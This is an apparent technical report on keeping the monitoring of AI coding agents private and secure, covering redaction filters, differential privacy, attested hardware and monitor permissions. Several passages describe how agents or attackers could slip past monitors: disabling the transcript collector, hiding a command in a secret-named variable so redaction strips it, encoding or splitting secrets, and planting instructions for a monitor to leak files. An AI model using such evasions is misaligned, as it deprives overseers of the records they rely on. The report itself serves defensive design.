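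Iqbal, who works for the security company Zscaler, analysed 28 minutes of one customer's network logs without decrypting the traffic. The logs showed Cursor, an AI code editor, making five uploads within about five seconds. Each was between 10 and 13 kilobytes and went to an address ending in "fsuploadfile". Iqbal concluded that the editor had sent 56 kilobytes of source code to an outside service. Existing data-loss software had not flagged the uploads. The inference is plausible, but Iqbal did not open the uploads to confirm it. A security team would find such an inference useful, but anyone who stole the logs could make it too.

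Names are often the most revealing metadata, because people choose them to be informative. A file called layoffs-march.xlsx reveals the main fact even if nobody opens it. Claude Code leaves file paths out of its events by default, but events from the desktop app can include the folders the user selected. It also exports the names of user-written skills. An organisation can replace such names with a category, such as "spreadsheet" or "custom skill".

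The destinations an agent contacts can reveal a client, a supplier or a doctor. If a company's agents suddenly start contacting a law firm that specialises in takeovers, someone reading the monitoring data can guess why without seeing any messages. Timing reveals habits such as working hours, as with Watcher's heartbeat.

Rare events are the hardest to hide. If only one person at a company uses the payroll tool, every record that mentions the tool is about her, even if it omits her name. The collector could change rare tool names to "other", but that would obscure the unusual events that monitoring is often meant to catch. A sensible compromise is to keep rare values in the security team's records and merge them into "other" in any copy that goes to a vendor or a wider audience.

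Hashing a value, which means replacing it with a fixed-length code calculated from it, may not hide it, because anyone who knows the method can calculate the codes of likely values and look for a match. A six-digit employee number has only a million possibilities, which a laptop can try in seconds. Anthropic says it exports the hash of a company's policy only when an administrator asks for it, because someone could recover a short policy by guessing. tianpan.co recommends mixing in a secret value, called a salt, that never leaves the organisation. This stops outsiders from guessing, but they can still see which records belong to the same unnamed person.

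### Totals instead of records

Some questions do not require individual records. To find out whether agents are opening more credential files this month than last, a collector inside the company can count the records and send out only the total.

A total can still identify someone if it covers only a few people, so organisations commonly set a minimum group size, such as 20 developers, and publish only figures that meet it. This can fail when two published groups overlap. Suppose one report covers 21 engineers, 7 of whose agents opened a payroll file, and another covers the 20 of those engineers who have worked there for over a month, 6 of whose agents opened it. Both groups meet the minimum, but subtracting one count from the other shows that the newest engineer's agent opened the file.

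Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each figure. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's data can therefore make any result only slightly more or less likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose this week the agents of 37 developers opened a credentials file. Each developer counts once, however many files the agent opened, so one person can change the total by at most 1. The collector adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large values unlikely. The distribution's scale is 1/ε, or 2 when ε = 0.5. If the random number is 2.6, the collector publishes 39.6, or 40 after rounding. About 95% of the time, the random number is within 2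 × ln 20 ≈ 6 of zero. A reader can see a rise from about 20 developers to about 40, but can't tell whether any particular developer is among them. Removing one developer would change the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65.

The protection weakens with every new report, because the values of ε add up. A year of weekly reports at 0.5 each gives a total of 26, which guarantees practically nothing. If the company wanted the whole year to stay within ε = 2, each weekly figure would need noise with a scale of 26, which is often larger than the changes it wants to measure. Publishing less often is usually better, since monthly reports would need a scale of only 6.

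Someone also has to hold the true count before adding the noise. If the developers do not trust the collector, each machine can add noise to its own answer instead, but the errors accumulate. With 400 machines and the same ε, the typical error in the total rises from about 3 to about 57, which would hide a true count of 37.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that Anthropic built to report on AI use in aggregate. A model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a description of each group. The system discards groups that come from too few people, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts can then learn what people use Claude for without reading the conversations.

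Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, since it relies on models to recognise and omit private details. *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, describes a later system that does offer one. It groups conversations with a differentially private method and chooses keywords for each group from noisy counts. A model then describes each group from those keywords, so a single conversation can have only a limited effect on the description. Another Google system from 2025 releases only noisy totals. It runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program and can prove which program it is running.

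All three systems protect people's privacy from the report's readers, but they read the conversations themselves, so someone still has to secure the computer that produces the report.

Totals are good for following trends, but they can't stop a single action. Under differential privacy, they can't reliably reveal one either, because the definition limits how much one developer's data can affect the result. Suppose an alarm based on the noisy weekly total goes off by mistake in 1% of normal weeks. With ε = 0.5, adding one developer whose agent steals a credential can raise that probability to at most 1.65%. If the total reliably revealed the theft, it would also show that the developer was in the data. Removing the noise would not help much, because the total would still arrive after the theft and would not identify the session.

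In 2024, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor that examined conversations one at a time could have missed the network. But Anthropic also had to know which accounts to remove, and a report containing only totals would not have identified them.

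## Removing secrets and personal data before export

Totals and closed schemas protect data by leaving the text out, but a grader has to read a command to decide whether it was reasonable. Redaction is the remaining control for text that the organisation still has to send. It removes or replaces sensitive values before the organisation passes the record on, but a filter can remove only the secrets it recognises.

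### Four ways to find a secret

Suppose the database password in the earlier MySQL command is orders2026, so the agent runs `mysql -h orders-db -u reports -porders2026`. A filter could look for the password in four ways.

Pattern rules match known key formats, such as a fixed prefix followed by 36 letters and digits. They are fast and easy to check, but they cannot recognize a password that somebody made up, because it has no fixed format. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that relies on such rules and lists what they miss: passwords, database connection strings, private keys in PEM format, login tokens and several cloud companies' keys. A typical .env file may contain several of these.

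Rules can also miss keys in formats they were written for. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surroundings. Mishra's scanner found at least 99.76% of the keys in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52.33% of keys that ended in a hyphen. Five rules required a "word boundary" after the key, where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character, and a hyphen followed by a quotation mark does not form one. Two of the rules missed these keys, and the other three matched only part of each key. In one common token format, this would affect about one key in 64.

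Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, had a different fault. It accepted a key only if it was followed by a character from a fixed list, so it could miss six of the nine key types it otherwise detected. TruffleHog, another popular scanner, had neither fault but recognised the fewest key types. Mishra's first attempt to fix the hyphen fault made two rules miss keys they had previously caught, so a company should rerun all its tests whenever it changes a rule.

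Randomness tests flag strings that resemble machine-made keys. A common measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. A random 40-character key from a 64-symbol alphabet typically scores about 4.8 bits per character, and the 40-digit identifier of a code change typically scores about 3.7. The password orders2026 scores 2.9. A threshold of 3.5 would catch the key, wrongly remove the harmless identifier and miss the password.

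Models can use the surrounding words to detect private data. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which is free to download and small enough to run on a laptop, marks names, addresses, phone numbers, secrets and four other kinds of private data. It might recognise orders2026 as a password from its place in the command, but it depends heavily on such clues. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test on invented examples, the filter found 70.8% of secrets when a description came just before the value, 41.6% when the description came after, and 36.1% when there was none, as would be the case in a log that prints only values.

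Exact matching compares the text with the organisation's own stored secrets. If orders2026 is in the company's password manager, the filter can find it without having to recognise a format. It will miss a developer's personal token, a customer's password, or a secret created since the list was last updated. If a stored password is very short or a common word such as "admin", the filter will also remove it from text where it isn't a password.

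The filter then needs access to every stored secret, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. It can hold keyed fingerprints of the secrets instead, but it must then check every stretch of text that is as long as a secret. If it checked only whole words, it would look up "-porders2026" and miss the secret "orders2026" inside it.

### Measured detection rates

The published tests cover quite different kinds of text. The table gives the share of sensitive values each filter found.

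| Text | Filter | Share found |
|---|---|---:|
| Code files from a collection called CredData | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 96.5% |
| Invented secrets with no surrounding description | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 36.1% |
| Generated keys ending in a hyphen | Mishra's scanner | 52.3% |
| 852 credentials planted in invented agent sessions | Category labels | 76.5% |
| The same 852 credentials | SlotGuard | 100% |
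| Highly sensitive personal data in invented records | Presidio | 7% |
| The same personal data | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% |
| The same personal data | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |

The 96.5% on CredData is measured per token, so the filter may have removed most of a secret and left the end visible. About a quarter of the tokens it marked as secret were not labelled as secrets in the dataset.

The rows on personal data come from *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a name-recognition model, found very little of the most sensitive data, a group that includes medical information, religion and dates of birth. Two human annotators often disagreed about which items belonged in that group, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but their disagreement can't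 explain a gap of 70 points. Claude did best, but a company that sent its raw records to Claude for cleaning would be giving Anthropic the data it wanted to remove. *RedactionBench* (2026) also found plenty of room for improvement. On its 200 documents, the best systems averaged 0.71 on a score that penalises both missed data and needless removal.

Models also seem to miss secrets in real code. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) collected 194 credentials from the JavaScript of 113 business applications. Human analysts found 27 of these after an AI model had missed them. The model therefore detected at most 86% of the credentials in the code, since the analysts may have missed some too.

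In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a trained model scored 0.985 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed secrets and false alarms. But it only had to sort strings that pattern rules had already picked out, which is easier than finding secrets from scratch, and the score doesn't account for secrets the patterns missed. *SDLog* (2025) reports that a trained model also beat the best pattern rules on software logs, which are closer to what a monitor receives.

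No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure what share of secrets a filter misses in real agent transcripts where people had marked every secret. The closest is the test of SlotGuard by Xia and Park, which used invented sessions. A company therefore has to measure its own filter's miss rate, for instance by planting fake credentials and counting how many the filter misses.

### How many secrets get through

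Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a week and 2% of those sessions contain one credential each. A filter that catches 95% of the 200 credentials misses 10 a week, or about 520 a year.

The company adds a second filter that catches 80% of credentials. If its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, it catches 8 of the 10 credentials that the first one missed and leaves 2. But on its own, the second filter would miss 40 of the original 200. If both filters miss the same formats, those 40 include all 10 that the first one missed, and all 10 still get through.

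The result also depends on how many sessions contain a credential. In the *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, users had pasted a credential into a prompt in 1,059 sessions, or 0.46%. At that rate, the first filter would miss about 2 credentials a week. At the rate Khan and K S found on one workstation (16 of 45 sessions), it would miss about 178 a week, even with one credential per session. The first rate excludes credentials in files and command output, and the second may well be too high, so the true rate for many companies may lie between them.

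One credential can also appear many times. A single GitHub token turned up 1,023 times in three sessions of the CAI Dataset. If a filter checked each appearance separately and caught 95%, it would miss about 51 copies, and a thief needs only one. The filter should therefore keep track of each secret it finds and remove every copy from the session.

A second filter helps most when it works differently from the first. Exact matching complements pattern rules because it doesn't depend on format. NovaFabric scans its records again after redaction, which can catch a failed replacement, but a second scan with the same rules will miss any data those rules don't cover. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, used Presidio for personal data and then TruffleHog for credentials. Each tool mostly looked for a different kind of data, so the second did little to check the first.

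### Where to redact

The organisation can redact inside the agent's process, at the collector or at the storage service. The later it does so, the more parties have already received the raw text.

| Place | Who already has the raw text | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | The developer's machine and usually the agent's model provider | The monitoring system never receives the secrets that the filter catches | Every machine needs the right version and settings |
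| Collector | Those parties and whoever runs the collector | One configuration covers many agents | It does not cover data sent by another route |
| Storage service | All of those parties and the storage company | Little work for the customer | The storage company has already received the secrets |

A filter in the agent's process can also protect data from the model provider if it acts before the agent sends anything to the model. SlotGuard replaces private values in the text that goes to the model, then restores them on the developer's machine when a tool needs them. Xia and Park measured a median delay of about 0.014 milliseconds per turn for SlotGuard's rules. An optional local model for recognising sensitive names took 742 milliseconds, which is probably too slow to run before every step.

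The collector is easier to manage. OpenTelemetry's redaction component, described in pkg.go.dev's *redactionprocessor* (2026), first deletes every field that is not on a permitted list, then masks forbidden values in the rest. Its maintainers rate it "beta" for traces and "alpha" for logs. In Grafana's version of the component, an empty permitted list removes everything, so a half-finished configuration loses data instead of leaking it. An administrator can also let all fields through and mask only the forbidden values, but then any sensitive value missing from the forbidden list is exported.

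Redaction at the storage service can protect the company's data from other customers, curious staff and later thieves, but the storage company still receives the secret. Watcher redacts Slack alerts only after the server has stored the raw transcript. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's filter runs before the data leaves the customer's network and, if not, whether the vendor writes the text to a queue, search index or backup before filtering it.

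Even on one machine, it matters when a filter runs. Entire, a tool that saves coding agents' transcripts in a project's Git repository, runs up to eight filters before it stores a transcript. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is an optional ninth that runs only when the developer uploads the transcript, so a name that only this filter can recognise stays in the local copy.

### Labels that preserve connections

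A filter that replaces every secret with "[REDACTED]" can hide a theft. Suppose an agent opens a .env file containing a GitLab token and a database password, then sends the password to an outside server. "[REDACTED]" appears in the monitor's copy of both the file and the outgoing request, so the monitor can't tell whether the values match. If the filter instead gives each secret its own consistent label, the file might show SECRET-4f1c and SECRET-a902, and the request SECRET-a902. The monitor can then detect that the agent sent out something it had read in the file, without receiving the password itself.

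A simple way to make such a label is to hash the value. This works for a long random key, but a thief can guess a phone number, just as they could guess the employee number described earlier. A ten-digit number has 10 billion possibilities, which take 10 seconds to try at a billion guesses a second. Grafana's component offers several plain hashes, including MD5 and SHA-3. SHA-3 is much stronger than MD5, but it doesn't help here because the thief can guess the phone number without breaking the hash.

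Grafana also offers HMAC, which mixes a secret key into the calculation. Like a secret salt, this stops outsiders from guessing the inputs, since a random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Anyone with the key can still search all the phone numbers in 10 seconds, so the key must stay with the filter and away from the company that stores the labels.

SlotGuard calculates its labels for file paths, email addresses and similar values as

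u(v) = HMAC_k(type ‖ v),

where v is the private value, k is a key created for each session, and ‖ joins the type and the value together. The same value of the same type gets the same code throughout a session and a different one in the next. This makes it harder to follow a person over time, but also stops a monitor from noticing a credential that an agent reads on Monday and sends out on Tuesday. A company that wants to catch such thefts could keep one key for a week. It should also consider leaving out the type, since a filter that called the same string a password in one place and a token in another would give it two labels.

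Even with keyed labels, an attacker who can put text into a session and read its labels can test guesses at a secret without knowing the key. If a web page contains a hundred likely passwords and the filter labels them all, the one whose label matches the label from the .env file is the real password. Organisations should therefore limit who can read the labels, even though the labels contain no secrets.

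### What filters miss

Encoding changes every character of a secret, so a filter that looks for patterns or exact matches won't find it. In the attack on Copilot described earlier, this was enough to get credentials past GitHub's scanner. A filter can also search for encoded versions of known secrets. For base64, a common encoding, it needs three versions of each secret, because the result depends on where the secret starts in the surrounding text. The filter will still miss secrets that an agent encodes with a method it invented.

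Filters can also miss secrets that are split across lines or messages. In Xia and Park's test of 852 credentials, the filter that used category labels leaked all 200 that were split and none of the others. SlotGuard caught the split credentials by keeping a record of related values during the session. Unusual spacing can hide private values too. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found only 63.1% of private values whose characters were broken up by spaces, and 81.2% of those broken up by new lines.

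Redaction can also miss data in images, as with the PixelLeak screenshots. Entire's documentation says that a screenshot containing a customer record reaches the remote repository intact, whether inside the transcript or in a separate folder. It also says that filters may miss secrets in filenames and binary files. A company that can't inspect images should leave them out of the record.

Error messages often contain the input that caused the failure. If a program can't connect to its database, it may print the whole connection string, including the password. Entire removes passwords from web addresses in its own error messages, which is sensible because these messages often go to a separate log. LiteLLM's guardrail logs had a similar leak.

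Entire has two settings for storing transcripts, and it runs the Privacy Filter under only one of them. The other is now the default for new projects, so a developer could turn the filter on and still upload transcripts that it never checked. Entire also keeps unredacted temporary copies of the project's source code. It does not upload these copies, but a developer could do so manually.

The filter may stop working. If the Privacy Filter is enabled but fails to start, Entire cancels the upload. This is safer for the data, but a monitor that stops receiving records could miss an attack. The machine could send the metadata immediately and hold back the text until the filter works again.

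### When redaction hides the evidence

De Bourcy and colleagues warn that excessive redaction can remove context needed for review and auditing. For example, their filter marks private web addresses and IP addresses, so it might hide from the monitor the address of the server to which an agent sent stolen files. The organisation can check the destination against its list of approved destinations before redaction and send the monitor only the result.

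Attempts to reduce over-redaction often create gaps. Entire doesn't scan fields that hold file paths, because long paths tend to look random, so a secret in one of those fields survives. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four filter designs by how much personal data they find and how many ordinary business terms they leave alone. Companies choosing a filter should measure both, because a filter that deleted all text would catch all the personal data but leave no business terms intact.

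An agent could also exploit the filter. Many filters remove any value assigned to a variable with a name like API_KEY. If an agent stored a destructive command in such a variable and then ran it, the filter might delete the command from the monitor's copy. A rule that runs on the machine before redaction would still check the full command.

There seems to be no published measurement of how redaction affects the accuracy of a monitor that looks for misbehaviour. The closest result is in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), which tests a method for working out which of several AI agents wrote each part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders made almost no difference to the method's performance in most of the nine arrangements tested, and reduced it slightly in two. But a monitor that looks for theft may depend on the values that redaction removes,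 so redaction could reduce its accuracy more.

Xia and Park's results suggest that the style of replacement can matter a lot. They gave four AI models 200 tasks based on redacted transcripts. With generic redaction, every model completed 2.5% of the tasks. With category labels, the models completed between 20.5% and 38.5%. With SlotGuard, which keeps file extensions and the safe parts of paths and replaces credentials with fake ones in the same format, they completed between 89.5% and 100%, close to their results on the original text. A monitor might cope better with missing details than these models did, because it judges the work instead of doing it. It might also mistake the fake credentials for real ones and raise false alarms. To check, a company can run its monitor on the same sessions with and without redaction and compare the alerts, provided that the unredacted test runs somewhere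 the company already trusts with the raw text.

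## Where the monitor runs, who can read its records and how long they last

Even a good filter leaves some secrets and a lot of private text in the records. The damage this can cause depends on where the organisation keeps the records, who can open them, and how soon it deletes them.

### Four places to run a monitor

A company can run its monitor on the agent's machine, on its own servers, at an outside vendor, or inside a trusted execution environment, where the hardware hides a running program's data even from the machine's administrator.

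| Place | Who sees the content | What an intruder gains | Could the agent tamper with the monitor? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's machine | The developer and programs running under her account | One developer's sessions | Yes, unless the monitor runs under an account that the agent can't control | Upkeep on every machine, and weaker models |
| Organisation's servers | Administrators and approved reviewers | Many teams' sessions | Only if it can reach the server, but it may be able to cut off the records | Hardware and staff |
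| Outside vendor | The same people, and perhaps the vendor's staff and suppliers | Possibly many customers' sessions | As for the organisation's servers | Fees and contracts |
| Trusted execution environment | The program inside, and whoever receives its output | Encrypted data, unless the program or hardware has a flaw | As for the organisation's servers | Special hardware, and a new check for every update |

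A monitor on the agent's machine exposes the least data but is the easiest to sabotage. A coding agent normally runs under the developer's account, so it can stop any program and change any file that the developer can. Running the monitor under a separate account helps, but many developers have administrator rights, which their agents may be able to use.

Moving the grader to a server solves only part of this problem, because a program on the developer's machine usually still collects the transcript. If the agent disables this program, the grader receives no transcript. The server should therefore raise an alarm if a machine stops sending records while its agent is still calling a model.

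A gateway between the agents and their models is harder to avoid. Apollo Research has connected Watcher to Aperture, a gateway made by the networking company Tailscale that collects logs from agents across an organisation. An agent with no other route to a model must go through such a gateway to get its next reply. But the gateway can record only the command that starts a script, not what the script then does by itself.

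OpenAI used similar reasoning for Control Room, a system it announced in November 2026 for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an ID, and the inference engine, the program that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor stops the job, Control Room marks the ID as terminated and the engine produces no more output for it. OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers' own code varies too much and changes too often to hold a critical safeguard.

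Control Room needs only an ID to stop a job. Other companies could also let one system stop agents and a different one read their transcripts. But stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds, and an agent can send out a password in less than one, so Control Room is no substitute for checking dangerous commands before they run. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests, which is safe but stops research.

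Many companies could sensibly run simple rules on the developer's machine, where the rules can stop a command at once, and run a grader on a server that the agent can't log in to. An outside vendor may offer a better grader, but the company then has to trust the vendor's staff and security, unless it can check for itself what the vendor's computer is doing.

### How attestation works

Attestation is the procedure by which a trusted execution environment proves to an outsider which program it is running. Suppose a bank wants a vendor to grade its agents' transcripts without letting the vendor's staff read them:

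1. The vendor publishes the monitor's code and a hash of the finished program. The bank, or an auditor it trusts, examines the code and approves the hash.
2. When the monitor starts, the processor hashes the software it has loaded and records the result where the monitor can't change it.
3. The monitor creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the environment, can decrypt it.
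4. The bank's client sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The processor returns a signed statement containing the hash, the public key and the nonce. The chip's manufacturer has certified the key that signs it.
6. The client checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the hash with the approved one. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
7. If everything matches, the client encrypts the transcript with the public key and sends it.

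The nonce stops the vendor from reusing an old statement from an honest version of the program. Including the public key stops the vendor from showing the bank a statement from one machine while receiving the transcripts on another.

If an engineer at the vendor added a line of code that saved every transcript to a log, the hash would change and the bank's client software would not send any data. A legitimate update would also stop the client from sending data until the bank approved the new hash, so the two companies have to coordinate every release.

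Phala's *Private Inference*, a vendor's description of its service, describes how the customer's own software verifies the statement, so the customer does not have to rely on Phala's word. Each side can also verify the other. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the environment receives the key that decrypts the model only after mutual attestation, which prevents the machine's operator from copying the model. A vendor could use this design to run a secret grading model on a customer's hardware.

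Large graders also need a graphics processor, which must pass a similar check. *OpenPcc* (2026) combines the two checks on hardware that companies can already buy. In a test with the language model Llama-3 8B on an Nvidia H100, the extra work for each request took less than 10% of the time the processor needed for one pass through the model. This figure excludes any slowdown from the protected hardware, and the model was much smaller than the graders that Watcher uses.

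### Apple's reviewed logs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It does not monitor agents, but Apple had to solve the related problem of keeping servers working when its own engineers are not allowed to see the data on them.

An Apple device sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software from a public list. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access that would let maintenance staff bypass the privacy protections, and it requires the same protections for metrics and error logs.

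The servers therefore have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, which would let an engineer log in and type commands. Apple says that only "pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics" can leave a server (quoted in Gruber, 2024). A program called splunkloggingd filters them on the way out. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company has published this program's source code, so outsiders can look for mistakes, and the company pays rewards for finding security flaws.

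This is close to a closed schema. The log accepts only entries that someone has defined and reviewed in advance, so a programmer can't log a whole request while debugging and then forget to remove the line. But engineers have less information to work with when a server fails in an unexpected way.

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the design in *PCC* (2024). It approved of the secure hardware and singled out non-targetability, the requirement that an attacker who takes over a few servers cannot steer a chosen person's requests to them. A monitoring vendor could copy this by spreading transcripts randomly over many servers. With 100 servers, an attacker who controlled one would get about 1% of the transcripts and could not choose whose. Apple also has outside auditors, and EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers the year to the end of April 2026.

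### What isolation leaves open

Unlike Apple's logs, which only have to describe a server's condition, a monitor's alerts have to describe what an agent did. Suppose the bank's attested monitor reads the MySQL command from the earlier example and returns a score of 8 with a written explanation. If the explanation quotes the command, the password leaves the environment even though the hardware worked and every check succeeded. An attacker could cause a similar leak by hiding an instruction in a web page for the monitor to copy the .env file into its explanation.

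The remedy is to give the monitor two outputs. The vendor receives only a category and a severity level. With 20 categories and 5 levels there are 100 possible alerts, so each carries at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The written explanation goes to the bank's own reviewers, encrypted with a key the vendor does not have.

Attestation can also succeed when the attested program is unsafe. *Is private inference real yet?* examines several commercial services that run models in trusted execution environments. In May 2026, one group of models on the redpill service started from development software that let the operator log in remotely. The script that set up this access was among the files the hardware had measured, so the attestation was accurate. A customer who checked that attestation had succeeded, but not what it attested to, would have missed the problem.

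*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists other parties that users of these systems still have to trust, including the hardware manufacturer, the network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems.

### Safety monitoring by the AI providers

No system described publicly in 2025 or 2026 seems to run a complete monitor of AI agents inside an attested environment and release only fixed alerts. The Google system mentioned earlier keeps its model in such an environment, but it produces usage statistics. The closest equivalents are two services that OpenAI and Anthropic use to look for misuse of their own models.

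OpenAI and Anthropic both want to compare requests over time. An OpenAI official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic's example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A monitor that discards each request after checking it couldn't link these requests.

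Anthropic began requiring data retention for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero data retention, under which the provider deletes them after answering. It may keep them longer if its safety systems flag them or the law requires it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models in November 2026, the newest being Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon Bedrock, a request to a model that requires retention fails if the customer has forbidden retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Older Claude models don't require retention.

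The rule was unpopular, as Anthropic had predicted, and in September the company announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports its public beta in November. The 30-day requirement remains, but customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If a scan finds a problem, both the customer and Anthropic get an alert. The customer's alert includes details of the transcript, but Anthropic can't open the data.

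Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate choices, so turning on one does not turn on the others. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Until the service is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

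Customers who qualify for zero data retention do not have to let OpenAI hold readable copies of their content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which examines content on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

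"Zero data retention" has come to mean that the provider keeps nothing readable, but a copy may still exist in the customer's cloud account. The customer should add this copy to its inventory, because an intruder who can use both the account and its encryption key can read everything there.

Customer-held keys also leave a gap, because an automated monitor has to decrypt text before reading it, and whoever controls the computer at that moment could copy it. OpenAI's August announcement describes keys and limits on staff access as protections, but does not mention attested hardware. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check the central claim until OpenAI published its technical white paper.

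Attested hardware would fill this gap, and OpenAI is testing it for the models themselves. Its Private Inference service, which entered trials with a small group of customers in November 2026, processes prompts in "attested confidential environments" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). OpenAI had not announced a price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, the engineer who leads this kind of work at OpenAI, argues that the same technology can support safety checks without routine human access to the data. It says that appeals, incidents and software updates are among the remaining difficulties. If a bank appeals after OpenAI blocks it because of an alert, OpenAI can't tell whether the alert was wrong unless the bank agrees to show it the text.

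### The monitor's own permissions

A monitor should have fewer permissions than the agents it watches, wherever it runs. It needs to read transcripts and send alerts, but it doesn't need to browse the web or log in to the systems where the agents work.

The monitor should have read-only access to the transcripts. Otherwise, an intruder who takes it over can erase the evidence. The monitor can add alerts to a separate store without being able to edit old ones. Another program, with no other powers, can delete records when they expire. A monitor that blocks actions also needs a way to refuse them, but this can be as narrow as Control Room's, which acts on a job ID.

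A firewall outside the monitor should block all its connections except those to one address for alerts and, if the grading model runs elsewhere, one for grading. Software updates are a common reason for allowing more connections. Apollo Research's *Supply chain security* describes a way to avoid this for Watcher. A different machine fetches each new version, the company inspects it and puts it in an internal registry, and the Watcher server downloads software only from that registry.

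The delay would protect a company from a malicious release like Trivy's if somebody discovered the attack before the company approved the update. It also postpones security fixes, because Watcher clients installed this way do not update automatically. Apollo warns that a checksum, a short code for verifying a download, detects a damaged file but not a compromised release channel. An attacker who can replace the file can usually replace its checksum too.

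The monitor's logins should expire quickly. Watcher's standard setup on Amazon's cloud, for example, renews its login to Apollo's software registry every eight hours. An eight-hour login stolen at a random moment works for four more hours on average, while a permanent key works until someone notices the theft. Short lifetimes do little against an intruder who stays on the machine and can copy each new login.

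The monitor should not store reusable keys for AI providers, because stored keys made the breach at Braintrust dangerous to its customers. A small internal service can hold the key instead and accept requests only from the monitor, for one grading model, up to a daily spending limit. An intruder could misuse the service while inside the monitor but could not steal the key. If the grading model runs in the company's own cloud account, the monitor can often use temporary credentials from the cloud provider instead of a permanent key.

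### Who may read the transcripts

Anthropic's rules for the conversations it retains are a reasonable starting point. By default, no employee can read these conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged something. Each access goes into a tamper-proof log that the reviewers can't suppress. This is Anthropic's own description, but customers can check part of it by adding their own access logs.

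A company could apply similar rules to its agents' transcripts. At first, a reviewer would see only the alert. If she needed the transcript, she would give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and her access to that session would end after an hour. An overnight attack may not leave time for approval, so the system could give her access immediately, and someone could review her decision the next day.

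The log of who reads transcripts should be kept on a system that neither the reviewers nor the database administrators can edit. If the log stops working, the safest response is to refuse access to transcripts, but Watcher lets requests through. The log should also cover direct database queries and restored backups, since a dishonest administrator would probably read transcripts that way.

Giving each team its own encryption key limits what one theft can expose. With 20 teams of similar size, a thief who copies the whole database and one key can read about a twentieth of the data. A vendor should also use a separate key for each customer, preferably one that the customer holds and can withdraw.

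Keys also help with deletion. If the company uses a new key for each team every month, it can destroy July's keys when July's transcripts expire, which makes the copies in old backups unreadable too. A copy that somebody decrypted earlier will survive, and so will anything sent to an outside grader.

Separation makes some monitoring harder. A monitor looking for one attack spread over several teams may need all 20 keys, and an intruder who controls the monitor would get them too. The company can limit the risk by releasing each key only while a scan runs, or by having the monitor compare scores and counts from different teams without combining their text.

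### How long records last

If a company produces records at a constant rate, the amount it stores is proportional to how long it keeps them. Keeping records for 30 days leaves about one twelfth as much in the store as keeping them for a year. In the earlier example, a filter missed 10 credentials a week. A thief who copied the store once would find about 43 of them if the company kept records for 30 days, and about 520 if it kept them for a year.

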